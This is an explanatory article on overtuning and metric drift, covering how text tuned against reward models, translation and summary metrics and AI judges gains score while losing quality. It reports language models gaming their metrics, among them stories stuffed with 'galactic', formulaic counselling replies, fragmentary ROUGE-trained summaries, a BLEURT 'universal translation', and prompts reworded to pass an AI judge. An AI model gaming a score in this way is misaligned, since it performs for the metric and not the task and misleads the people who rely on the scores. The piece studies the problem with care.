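# Overtuning and metric drift in language model text optimised against a metric

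## What it means to tune text against a metric

Tuning text against a metric means training a language model, or selecting or revising what it writes, to get a higher quality score from an automatic procedure. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write short stories that would score well on a reward model, a program that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. The score kept rising over 200 training steps, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

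Over the same run, the stories' scores on an outside benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. In that benchmark, another language model scores stories against a list of criteria, so the evidence of decline consists of two conflicting automatic scores and a word that anyone can see repeating. The run produced 512 stories at each step, about 100,000 in total. Developers use metrics because human graders would be too slow and too expensive to keep up with training.

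### Kinds of metric

The simplest metrics count words. BLEU, a long-standing metric in machine translation, scores a machine's translation by how many short word sequences (n-grams) it shares with a human reference translation. As *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) notes, BLEU emphasises precision, meaning the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in the reference. It also penalises brevity, because otherwise a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match. ROUGE is a similar metric for summaries. A good paraphrase can score badly on either because it shares few words with the reference.

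Learned metrics replace the counting with a model trained on human ratings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that takes the source sentence, the machine's translation and a human reference, and predicts the score a person would give. On English-to-German translations from 2019, its best version ranked about 71% of pairs the way people did, against about 62% for BLEU. (The paper reports this as Kendall's tau, 0.427 against 0.248, which is agreements minus disagreements over the total.) That version still ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly, even though the test had excluded pairs whose human scores were close. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) uses only the reference and the machine's text, while CometKiwi, a later relative of COMET, needs no reference.

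Learned metrics can consistently favour the text readers like less, even before anyone tunes against them. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and machine translations of literary passages. When the readers clearly agreed, they usually favoured the human version. Every automatic metric tested gave the machine translations a better average score, and each correlated slightly or moderately negatively with the readers' judgements.

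A reward model takes in a prompt and a reply, and puts out a single number, which Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, an essay on language models and literary value, gloss as "goodness". Its training data are pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

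P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred reply, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so a score of 12 means nothing on its own. Nor does the formula settle what to score a kind of text that never appeared in the pairs.

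An AI judge is a general language model instructed to grade text, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. It reads one or more texts and gives a mark, a pass or fail, or a preference. The judge behind the story benchmark gives each story 0 to 20 on 22 criteria, nine of which are faults scored in reverse. A judge needs no training data, so it is easy to set up and easy to trust too early. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 directories. The judge exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

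### One object, two research communities

A reward model and a learned translation metric both take in text and output a score that the developer hopes will agree with human judgments. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues at length that the two are alike. The main difference is that developers use a metric to evaluate a system and a reward model to train one. The same model can be tried in both roles. BLEURT's developers, for example, published it as a metric in 2020, and by 2021 another group was testing it as a reward for training translation systems.

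Gehrmann measured how often researchers in the two fields cite each other by sampling up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. Gehrmann sorted the citations by keywords in titles and abstracts, and warns against relying on the exact figures.

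To see whether the separation does any harm, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation questions of RewardBench-M. This benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the translation that people rated higher, and its creators had not tried a translation metric on it. For translations into Chinese, CometKiwi picked correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B, both far larger language models. For translations into German, it scored 68%, one point behind Aya and seven ahead of GPT-4o. It did badly on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, against 71% and 77% for GPT-4o. The results are mixed, but good for a model of that size and age.

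Gehrmann also tried the reverse, prompting language models to judge whether articles supported their summaries in SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements about summaries. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with people's, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on SEAHORSE's own data. That training gave the metric an advantage on this test, so the result doesn't establish that dedicated metrics are better in general. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agree with each other on 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models respond to similar features of the text.

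A metric usually measures one narrow quality, using a definition that other laboratories can share. A reward model for a chat assistant must also score refusals and offensive language according to its company's policies, so two companies' reward models can disagree without either being broken. Gehrmann recommends that the fields that build metrics and reward models share methods but remain separate. Here, the word *metric* covers all of these procedures, whichever community built them.

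### Four routes from a score to a text

Choosing among outputs does not change the model. In best-of-n, the model writes n candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had small Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair of their own stories, and keep the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, supplied the gold score, the measure of quality that a study treats as the truth. By that measure, the chosen stories beat single drafts from n = 2 upwards, and the margin grew with n. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a related method that keeps the candidate a metric rates most similar, on average, to all the others.

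Training goes further and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In the story experiment, each step took 32 prompts, sampled 16 stories for each and scored them all. The update then made stories that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the rest less likely. When Baldo and colleagues ran the same procedure on a counselling assistant, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

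Developers can also use a score to select training data. Baldo and colleagues did this when they tried to repair their counselling reward model. They kept as good examples only replies that scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model and showed none of the bad habits they had listed, and they paired each with a reply that did show one. This gave them about 15,000 new pairs for training a replacement. Developers can filter the examples that a writing model imitates in the same way. In both cases, errors in the old score can pass into the new model through the data.

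The last route is to revise the prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that identified defects and gave reasons, and an AI judge that passed or failed its output. Revising the prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* calls this sort of prompt change "semantically vacuous".

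Wahi's paper presents a framework without new experiments, but its comparison of training, selection and prompts is useful to anyone who has to check the results later. Selection can only return text that the model already had some chance of writing, whereas training can turn a very rare habit into the default. A prompt is the easiest to inspect because anyone can read it, but one added line applies to every later input and may change the output a great deal.

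### Overtuning, artifacts and drift

Tuned text is text that has come through any of these routes. Overtuning is optimising past the point where a higher score means better text. Quality may fall from there, as the story benchmark suggests, or it may stay put while the score rises, as it did with the defect finder. (Quality often improves before it declines, and the next section takes up why.)

An artifact is a feature of tuned text that the metric rewards or ignores and that makes the text worse for readers. "Galactic" is one, and the counselling experiment has subtler ones. When a client wrote that praying was all they could do, the model trained on the reward model alone praised prayer, went over the grandfather's health and what was coming up on Thursday, and ended by offering to change the subject or carry on. Baldo and colleagues trained another version on the reward model plus penalties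 for such habits, and it asked what the client was praying about.

Some artifacts don't show in a single text. One reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and a reader who sees only that reply can't know that most of the others open the same way. Hua and Raley call the house style of current chatbots "reward model prosody", and say its ornaments include the em dash and the emphatic group of three. This is a critical interpretation, not a measurement, but the list of bad habits from the counselling experiment also includes em-dash overuse, found in replies that the reward model had scored above average.

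Metric drift is a change over time in the quality that a given score indicates. It can happen because the text changes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their baseline models. Agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, on summaries from a model trained on human preferences. Drift can also happen because the metric changes. Baldo and colleagues had two AI judges score the same counselling conversations, and the judges' average scores were 3.80 and 4.06 out of 6. A laboratory that switched from the first judge to the second between evaluations could report progress on text that had not changed.

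*Adversarially tuned* here describes text tuned hard enough against a metric to exploit the metric's errors. "Adversarially" refers to the pressure and does not require bad intent or awareness of the errors. As Wahi points out, keeping whatever scores high is enough. Suppose that one draft in a hundred has a flaw that makes the metric score it above every draft without the flaw. Best-of-n then returns a flawed draft with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, about 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100. People can also tune text against detectors of AI writing, where the metric is a classifier's estimate of whether a person wrote it.

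In a human adversarial audit, people search for texts whose metric score doesn't match their quality. Ordinary human evaluation averages ratings over a sample, and the average can be good even when a few texts are terrible.

### Goodhart's law

The usual summary of the problem is Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is adequate as a warning, but it doesn't specify when the score diverges from quality, by how much, or how to detect the divergence.

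Taken literally, the law is also false for some metrics. Wahi gives the example of a metric equal to true quality plus a constant. It gives every text the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so no amount of best-of-n selection on it would make the text worse on average. Real metrics lie somewhere between that and useless. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising against ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a lower level, than optimising against their reward models. Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model against an AI judge while adding a new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps. The model was still improving after 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

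In the "galactic" case, the numerical warning came from a second automatic metric. A second metric can provide such a warning only if it does not share the errors of the metric used in training. It is most likely to share those errors under metric interference, the use of the same or a related metric both to tune a system and to evaluate it.

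## Why a rising score stops meaning better text

When a developer keeps whichever text or prompt scores highest, the winner tends to be good but also overrated by the metric. The overrating can come from luck in a small test, from ordinary errors in the metric, or from a rare kind of text that the metric badly overrates. Retesting on new items removes the effect of luck. Ordinary errors make the improvement smaller but don't cancel it. The rare kind of text can leave the developer with something worse than the original.

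### Luck in a small test

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer writes 50 prompts for a classification task, that every one of them has a true accuracy of 70%, and that the developer tests each on 200 items. The standard error, which is the typical gap between measured and true accuracy, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent normal draws lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt will report about 77%. On fresh items it will score about 70% again. The developer has lost nothing by choosing it, since no other prompt was better, but the reported number is wrong by 7 points. (If all 50 prompts share the same 200 items, they tend to fail on the same ones, and the winner's lead over the rest is smaller.)

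Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen without training a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that it arises whenever researchers compare alternatives on one labelled dataset and report the winner's score from the same data, even if the alternatives are versions of a questionnaire. This includes trying out variants by hand. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) warn that people who informally try different ways of preparing their data often don't realise they are tuning, and so don't report it or allow for it.

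Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give overtuning a formal definition for a neighbouring problem, the search for the best settings of a machine learning algorithm. The search tries one setting after another and always holds on to the one with the lowest validation error so far. Write λ(t) for the setting it holds after t trials, and test(λ) for that setting's true error on new data. Then

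overtuning at t = test(λ(t)) − the lowest test(λ(s)) for any s ≤ t.

Overtuning is how much worse the current choice truly is than the best choice the search has held so far. Schneider and colleagues distinguish it from meta-overfitting, which is the current choice's true error minus its validation error. The example of 50 equal prompts has about 7 points of meta-overfitting and no overtuning. Overtuning occurs only if the search replaces a prompt with one that is truly worse. Suppose it switches from a prompt with a measured accuracy of 73% and a true accuracy of 72% to one with a measured accuracy of 76% and a true accuracy of 69%. The reported score rises by 3 points while the true accuracy falls by 3.

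Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the published records of seven large benchmark studies to see how often overtuning occurs. About 60% of searches showed none. About 10% lost all their gains and ended with a setting no better than the one they started from. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches that hardly improved on their starting point, because the relative measure is unreliable when there is almost no gain to lose. The results also varied widely between studies. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned.

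Larger datasets made overtuning rarer and milder, as did repeated cross-validation, which averages the error over many different splits of the data. Longer searches made it more likely, though the effect levelled off. Stopping the search early helped only a little in the one setting where Schneider and colleagues could test it. Most of this evidence comes from prediction on tables of data, so the definition of overtuning applies to language models but the percentages don't.

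In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) directly measured how far the score used to select a language model's text can overstate its real accuracy. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into types and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set, which was reused in every round. They measured real accuracy on another 600 items that the loop never saw. The final selection score overstated real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the selection set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Two widely used prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated accuracy, by up to 26 and 7 points respectively with 16 validation items.

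The 50-prompt example understates the problem because it makes all the candidates equally good. In the runs where Hu and Tang measured every candidate, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. When most changes are harmful, noise can lead the loop to accept ones that lower accuracy. For example, if a rewrite lowers accuracy by 3 points and the comparison has a standard error of 3 points, the loop will accept the rewrite about 16% of the time and record an average gain of about 1.6 points when it does. Hu and Tang show that in a simplified model, where every rewrite is equally harmful and every round uses fresh items, accuracy falls steadily while the loop records a gain for each accepted change. They saw declines in their exploratory runs, but not in the pre-registered runs that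 followed.

Reusing the same items may even slow the decline. An instruction that won by luck has an inflated score, which the next rewrite has to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It could block both bad changes and good ones. Their results are consistent with lock-in but don't isolate it as the cause.

A simple fix for the misleading number is to score the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop has never used. This removes the bias on average, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. Improving how the loop chooses instructions was harder. Over a whole run, none of the more cautious acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested beat simply keeping whichever instruction scored higher.

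### Errors that a retest repeats

Fresh items help only if the scoring procedure is right on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where it isn't. An analyst fits a straight line to predict an outcome from the size of a treatment, and the line predicts well on held-out data. The analyst then picks the treatment the line rates best, but its actual benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't prevent this, because the line is accurate across the treatments in the data but wrong at the extreme one the analyst chooses.

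Text metrics have errors of this sort. A reward model that overrates a story today will overrate the same story tomorrow. The simplest way to represent this is to write

score = quality + error,

with quality and error independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that the expected quality of a text with a given score then follows

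gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

In this case, quality and score are jointly normal, so the best prediction of quality from score is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of quality, that covariance equals Var(quality).

If quality and error have equal variance, a text that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the same text is on average 0.75 points better. The 50 equal prompts are the limiting case, in which quality doesn't vary and the whole gain is error.

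This effect is regression to the mean. The selected text is not as good as its score suggests, but a higher score still means better text on average, however far the selection goes. So the effect can't explain why the stories in the "galactic" run got worse on the outside benchmark.

Whether stricter selection keeps improving quality depends partly on how the metric's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, a text with an extremely high score is most likely an ordinary text with an extremely large error, and the gain in quality shrinks back towards zero as selection gets stricter. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed and independent of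 quality, and quality has no upper limit, the gain keeps growing indefinitely.

If a metric's errors are independent of quality, selecting texts by score can't push average quality below its starting point, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. A better text needs a smaller upward error to reach any given score, so selection always favours better texts, if only slightly. Selection can lower average quality only if the errors that raise scores tend to come with lower quality.

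### A rare defect with a very high score

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a defect that the metric scores above everything else, like the flaw in the earlier best-of-n example. The chance that best-of-n returns a defective text is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. A developer who read 200 ordinary outputs before turning on selection would probably not have seen the defect.

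Together, the defect and the ordinary errors described earlier make quality rise and then fall. For example, suppose quality and error among ordinary texts each have a standard deviation of 1, average quality is 0, and a defective text has a quality of −5.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that best-of-n returns a defective text | Average quality of the chosen text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.03 |
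| 50 | 4.9% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −2.3 |

Up to about 50 candidates, having more ordinary texts to choose from raises average quality more than the growing risk of picking a terrible text lowers it. Beyond that, average quality falls. The metric's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show where the decline begins. The average at n = 100 also doesn't show that a reader would get nine very good texts for every terrible one.

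The numbers are invented, and where the peak falls depends on how common and how bad the defect is. The peak comes earlier when the defect is more common. If the metric scores something too highly that the model already writes half the time, quality may not rise at all.

### Gao and colleagues' measurement

Gao and colleagues carried out the founding study of how this happens in language models. People had noticed the rise and fall before, but plotting it accurately takes far more human judgements than anyone could afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its output as the gold score. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. Then they tuned GPT-3 models against the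 proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

They tuned in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, the kind of training used in the story experiment. To put both on one scale, they measured how far each had moved the model's output from where it began, using KL divergence. For an original distribution Q and a tuned distribution P, this is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

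summed over all possible texts x. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 4 nats, a typical text from the tuned model is about 55 times as likely under that model as it was under the original.

For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence without any measurement. Let u be the share of the original model's texts that score below a given text. Best-of-n makes that text n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the texts that win gives

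KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie, so Wahi gives the formula as an upper bound. The bound grows very slowly with the number of candidates, from 5.9 nats at 1,000 to 10 nats at 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

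best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly it later declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit new results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they note that it probably doesn't hold near that point.

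With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the first formula peaks at 1.0 when α − 2βd = 0, which is at d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or best-of-n with about 147 candidates. At n = 1,000 the gain is still 0.95, a drop that a developer would hardly notice. At n = 60,000 it is 0.66, about a third below the peak. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million candidates, so a developer using best-of-n with these coefficients would run out of money long before the text became worse than the original.

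Reinforcement learning does not slow divergence in this way. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew about in proportion to the steps. But reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to reach either the improvement or the decline. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning had a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on and a somewhat higher gold score at its peak.

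Gao and colleagues attribute α to regression to the mean, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the beginning. They attribute most of β to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it has stopped helping. Both explanations are interpretations of the fitted curves, since the experiment didn't vary the two causes separately.

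### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all reward model sizes and explain the differences through β alone, which fell as the reward model grew. The larger reward models didn't improve the text faster at first, but the developer could tune against them for longer.

More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, additional comparisons improved the gold score and narrowed the gap between the two scores. Quadrupling the data with new comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

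The size of the model being tuned mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from tuning. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable model might be expected to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Two sizes are too few to settle how much model size matters, especially as both are small by current standards.

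Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect of pausing at intervals to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model. With k such rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term, βd log k, which offsets the decline but does not reduce regression to the mean. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test it experimentally.

### What the gold model leaves out

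Gao and colleagues give a series of sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single draft rambled about mussels and got a gold score of −0.52. The best of 10 drafts was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 drafts, the winner was a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, the winner was a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability" in a road, with a gold score of 0.55.

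So the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. One riddle proves little, and Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the smooth average curve. But it shows that the experiment can't detect the gold model's mistakes. The experiment defines quality as the gold model's output, so it counts those mistakes as successes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves show the gap between a proxy and the process that labelled its training data, but not the gap between the labels people give and what they want. A human rater may pick an answer that only looks right. The proxies and the gold model were also built on the same architecture. If they share errors, text that exploits those errors will raise both scores, and the experiment will understate the damage. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, because the answer with the higher gold score always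 won, whereas human raters disagree with each other.

It is reasonable to expect some form of this rise and fall in people's judgements too, but nobody can use α and β from these experiments to calculate the n at which readers of a particular chat assistant would start to prefer the earlier version. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

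### KL penalties

Since quality falls when the tuned model moves too far, an obvious precaution is to charge it for moving. Developers commonly train the model to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model,

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to home. The hope is that the model stays among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the effect of stopping the tuning early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without a penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalty is useful when λ happens to stop the model near its peak gold score, and choosing that λ requires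 an independent measure of quality.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods degrade in a similar way when they are allowed a larger KL divergence.

The penalty also has a theoretical weakness, because a small divergence can hide a very large error. For example, a metric might score almost every text near 0 but one text in 10,000 at 1,000. A tuned model that writes such texts once in 100 outputs, and otherwise writes exactly as before, raises its average score by about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.04 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two drafts. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the scores of the original model's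 outputs are heavy-tailed, a tuned model can combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a model's text may be no better than the original's.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and mostly didn't find them. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on text from a chat model, but harder to classify on random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it in 1% of outputs would require about 13 nats of KL divergence. Doing so would raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

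That is reassuring about those two models and this particular failure, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty is enough. The theorem that guarantees continued improvement with light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. A defect like the pothole answer only has to score a little higher than the sponge, which can happen without a heavy tail.

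### How much tuning the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't describe the effect as cleanly as the effect of reward model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for it. If developers have M comparisons and allow the tuned model a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

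√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. The K part reflects how far the model can move, since a model that stays near the original can only favour good answers so much. The log M part reflects how much the developer can learn about which answers are better. Aouad and colleagues treat tuning as choosing the best item from a set whose values are normally distributed, using only a list of pairwise comparisons. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different items, and the best of m normal draws lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The proof lets the developer use the comparisons in any way, so no method of training the reward model can get around this limit.

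The achievable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Under the simple form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Doubling the gain achievable with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by repeating Gao and colleagues' design with newer and larger models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters for the gold score, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts they had 8,192 answers, and they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

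For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when Aouad and colleagues made the smallest proxy's training labels noisy. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

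The practical advice is to let K grow in line with log M, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overtuning. This gives a growth rate for K but not a specific value, because the full bound also depends on the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which developers have no obvious way to measure. The bound also describes a gain that levels off, so it doesn't predict how steeply quality falls when a real reward model's errors dominate.

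As in 2022, Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of human readers. They list human preferences and actual training as things still to test. Their second tuning method imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 existing answers, without updating a model's weights.

### Why distance does not rank the methods

The method that moves the model least, as measured by KL divergence, is not necessarily the safest. Gao and colleagues advised against using KL divergence to compare methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

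Wahi gives a counterexample with only three possible outputs. The original model writes each of them a third of the time, and all three are equally good, but the metric scores the second 1 and the others 0. One method can shift the model to writing the first output 70% of the time and the others 15% each. This produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Another method can only raise the second output from 33% to 40%, at the expense of the third. Its divergence is 0.013, about a twentieth as much, yet it exploits the metric's error because it can move the model towards the overrated output.

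The KL divergence between the tuned and original models limits how much tuning can change the metric's average error. If the errors all lie within a range of width M (an error range here, not a number of comparisons), the average can change by at most M√(KL/2). For a range of width 1, that limit is 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 19 candidates, the limit is 1, but the average of errors within that range can never change by more than 1 anyway.

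In a slightly larger example from the same paper, the effect of optimisation depends heavily on which outputs the metric misjudges. Wahi calculates the results exactly for five possible outputs, without using a language model. The original model's average quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One metric overrates the two rarest outputs, which the model produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. As in Gao and colleagues' measurements, quality under best-of-n first rises, reaching 0.68 at n = 8, and then falls towards 0.10 as best-of-n selects the rarest output more often.

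The other metric overrates the most common output, which is also the worst and already makes up half of what the model writes. Quality never rises with this metric. Choosing between just two candidates cuts average quality from 0.31 to 0.18, and more candidates lower it further. Wahi also includes a rough stand-in for revising a prompt, a method that can shift the probabilities only back and forth along one direction, and only by a limited amount. This method finished at a quality of 0.60 with the metric that overrates rare outputs, where the restriction kept it from concentrating on the worst of them, but at 0.04 with the metric that overrates the common one.

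## Experiments in which tuned text got worse

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human readers. In an earlier experiment, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summarisation model on ROUGE. Its summaries scored higher, but human readers found them much harder to read.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues first trained a model to imitate summaries that people had written for CNN and Daily Mail articles, then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the model's summary and the human-written reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than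 the other, and less likely if it scored lower.

ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. Five people then rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it. Average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32.

For one article, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a race in Bahrain, the summary from the imitation stage scored 41.58 on ROUGE-1 and the one from the ROUGE-trained model scored 50.00. The higher-scoring summary opened with two good sentences, then broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps", and ended with the single words "In" and "And". Short, broken-off sentences near the end were the most common readability problem in the ROUGE-trained summaries. A fragment can still match words in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether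 the words form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues trained with ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

The remedy was to keep training the model to predict the human-written summaries while also training it on ROUGE. This mixed model kept about 55% of the gain in ROUGE-1, and people rated it the best of the three models, with 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. Its lead was small over the imitation-only model and larger over the ROUGE-only model. Choosing by ROUGE-1 alone would have selected the ROUGE-only model, which people rated the least readable.

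*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric probably amplifies its flaws. When the reward was a learned metric instead, human ratings of relevance improved significantly.

### One translation for every sentence

A learned metric can also fail, sometimes much more dramatically. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned ordinary translation models in six language directions, each on a single metric. Most runs were fairly stable, but when they tuned an English-to-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

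The model had largely stopped translating. It produced the same German text, praising a hotel's location and staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. For another 386 it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. The text contains a non-word, "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). BLEURT is supposed to compare a translation with a reference, and most of its scores lie between 0 and 1. Yet this text scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

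They used a method called minimum risk training. For each source sentence, the model proposes 12 candidate translations and the metric scores each against the reference. Training then reduces

risk = Σ P(candidate) × loss(candidate),

where a higher metric score means a lower loss. As in the story experiment, each update favours the candidates that score above average.

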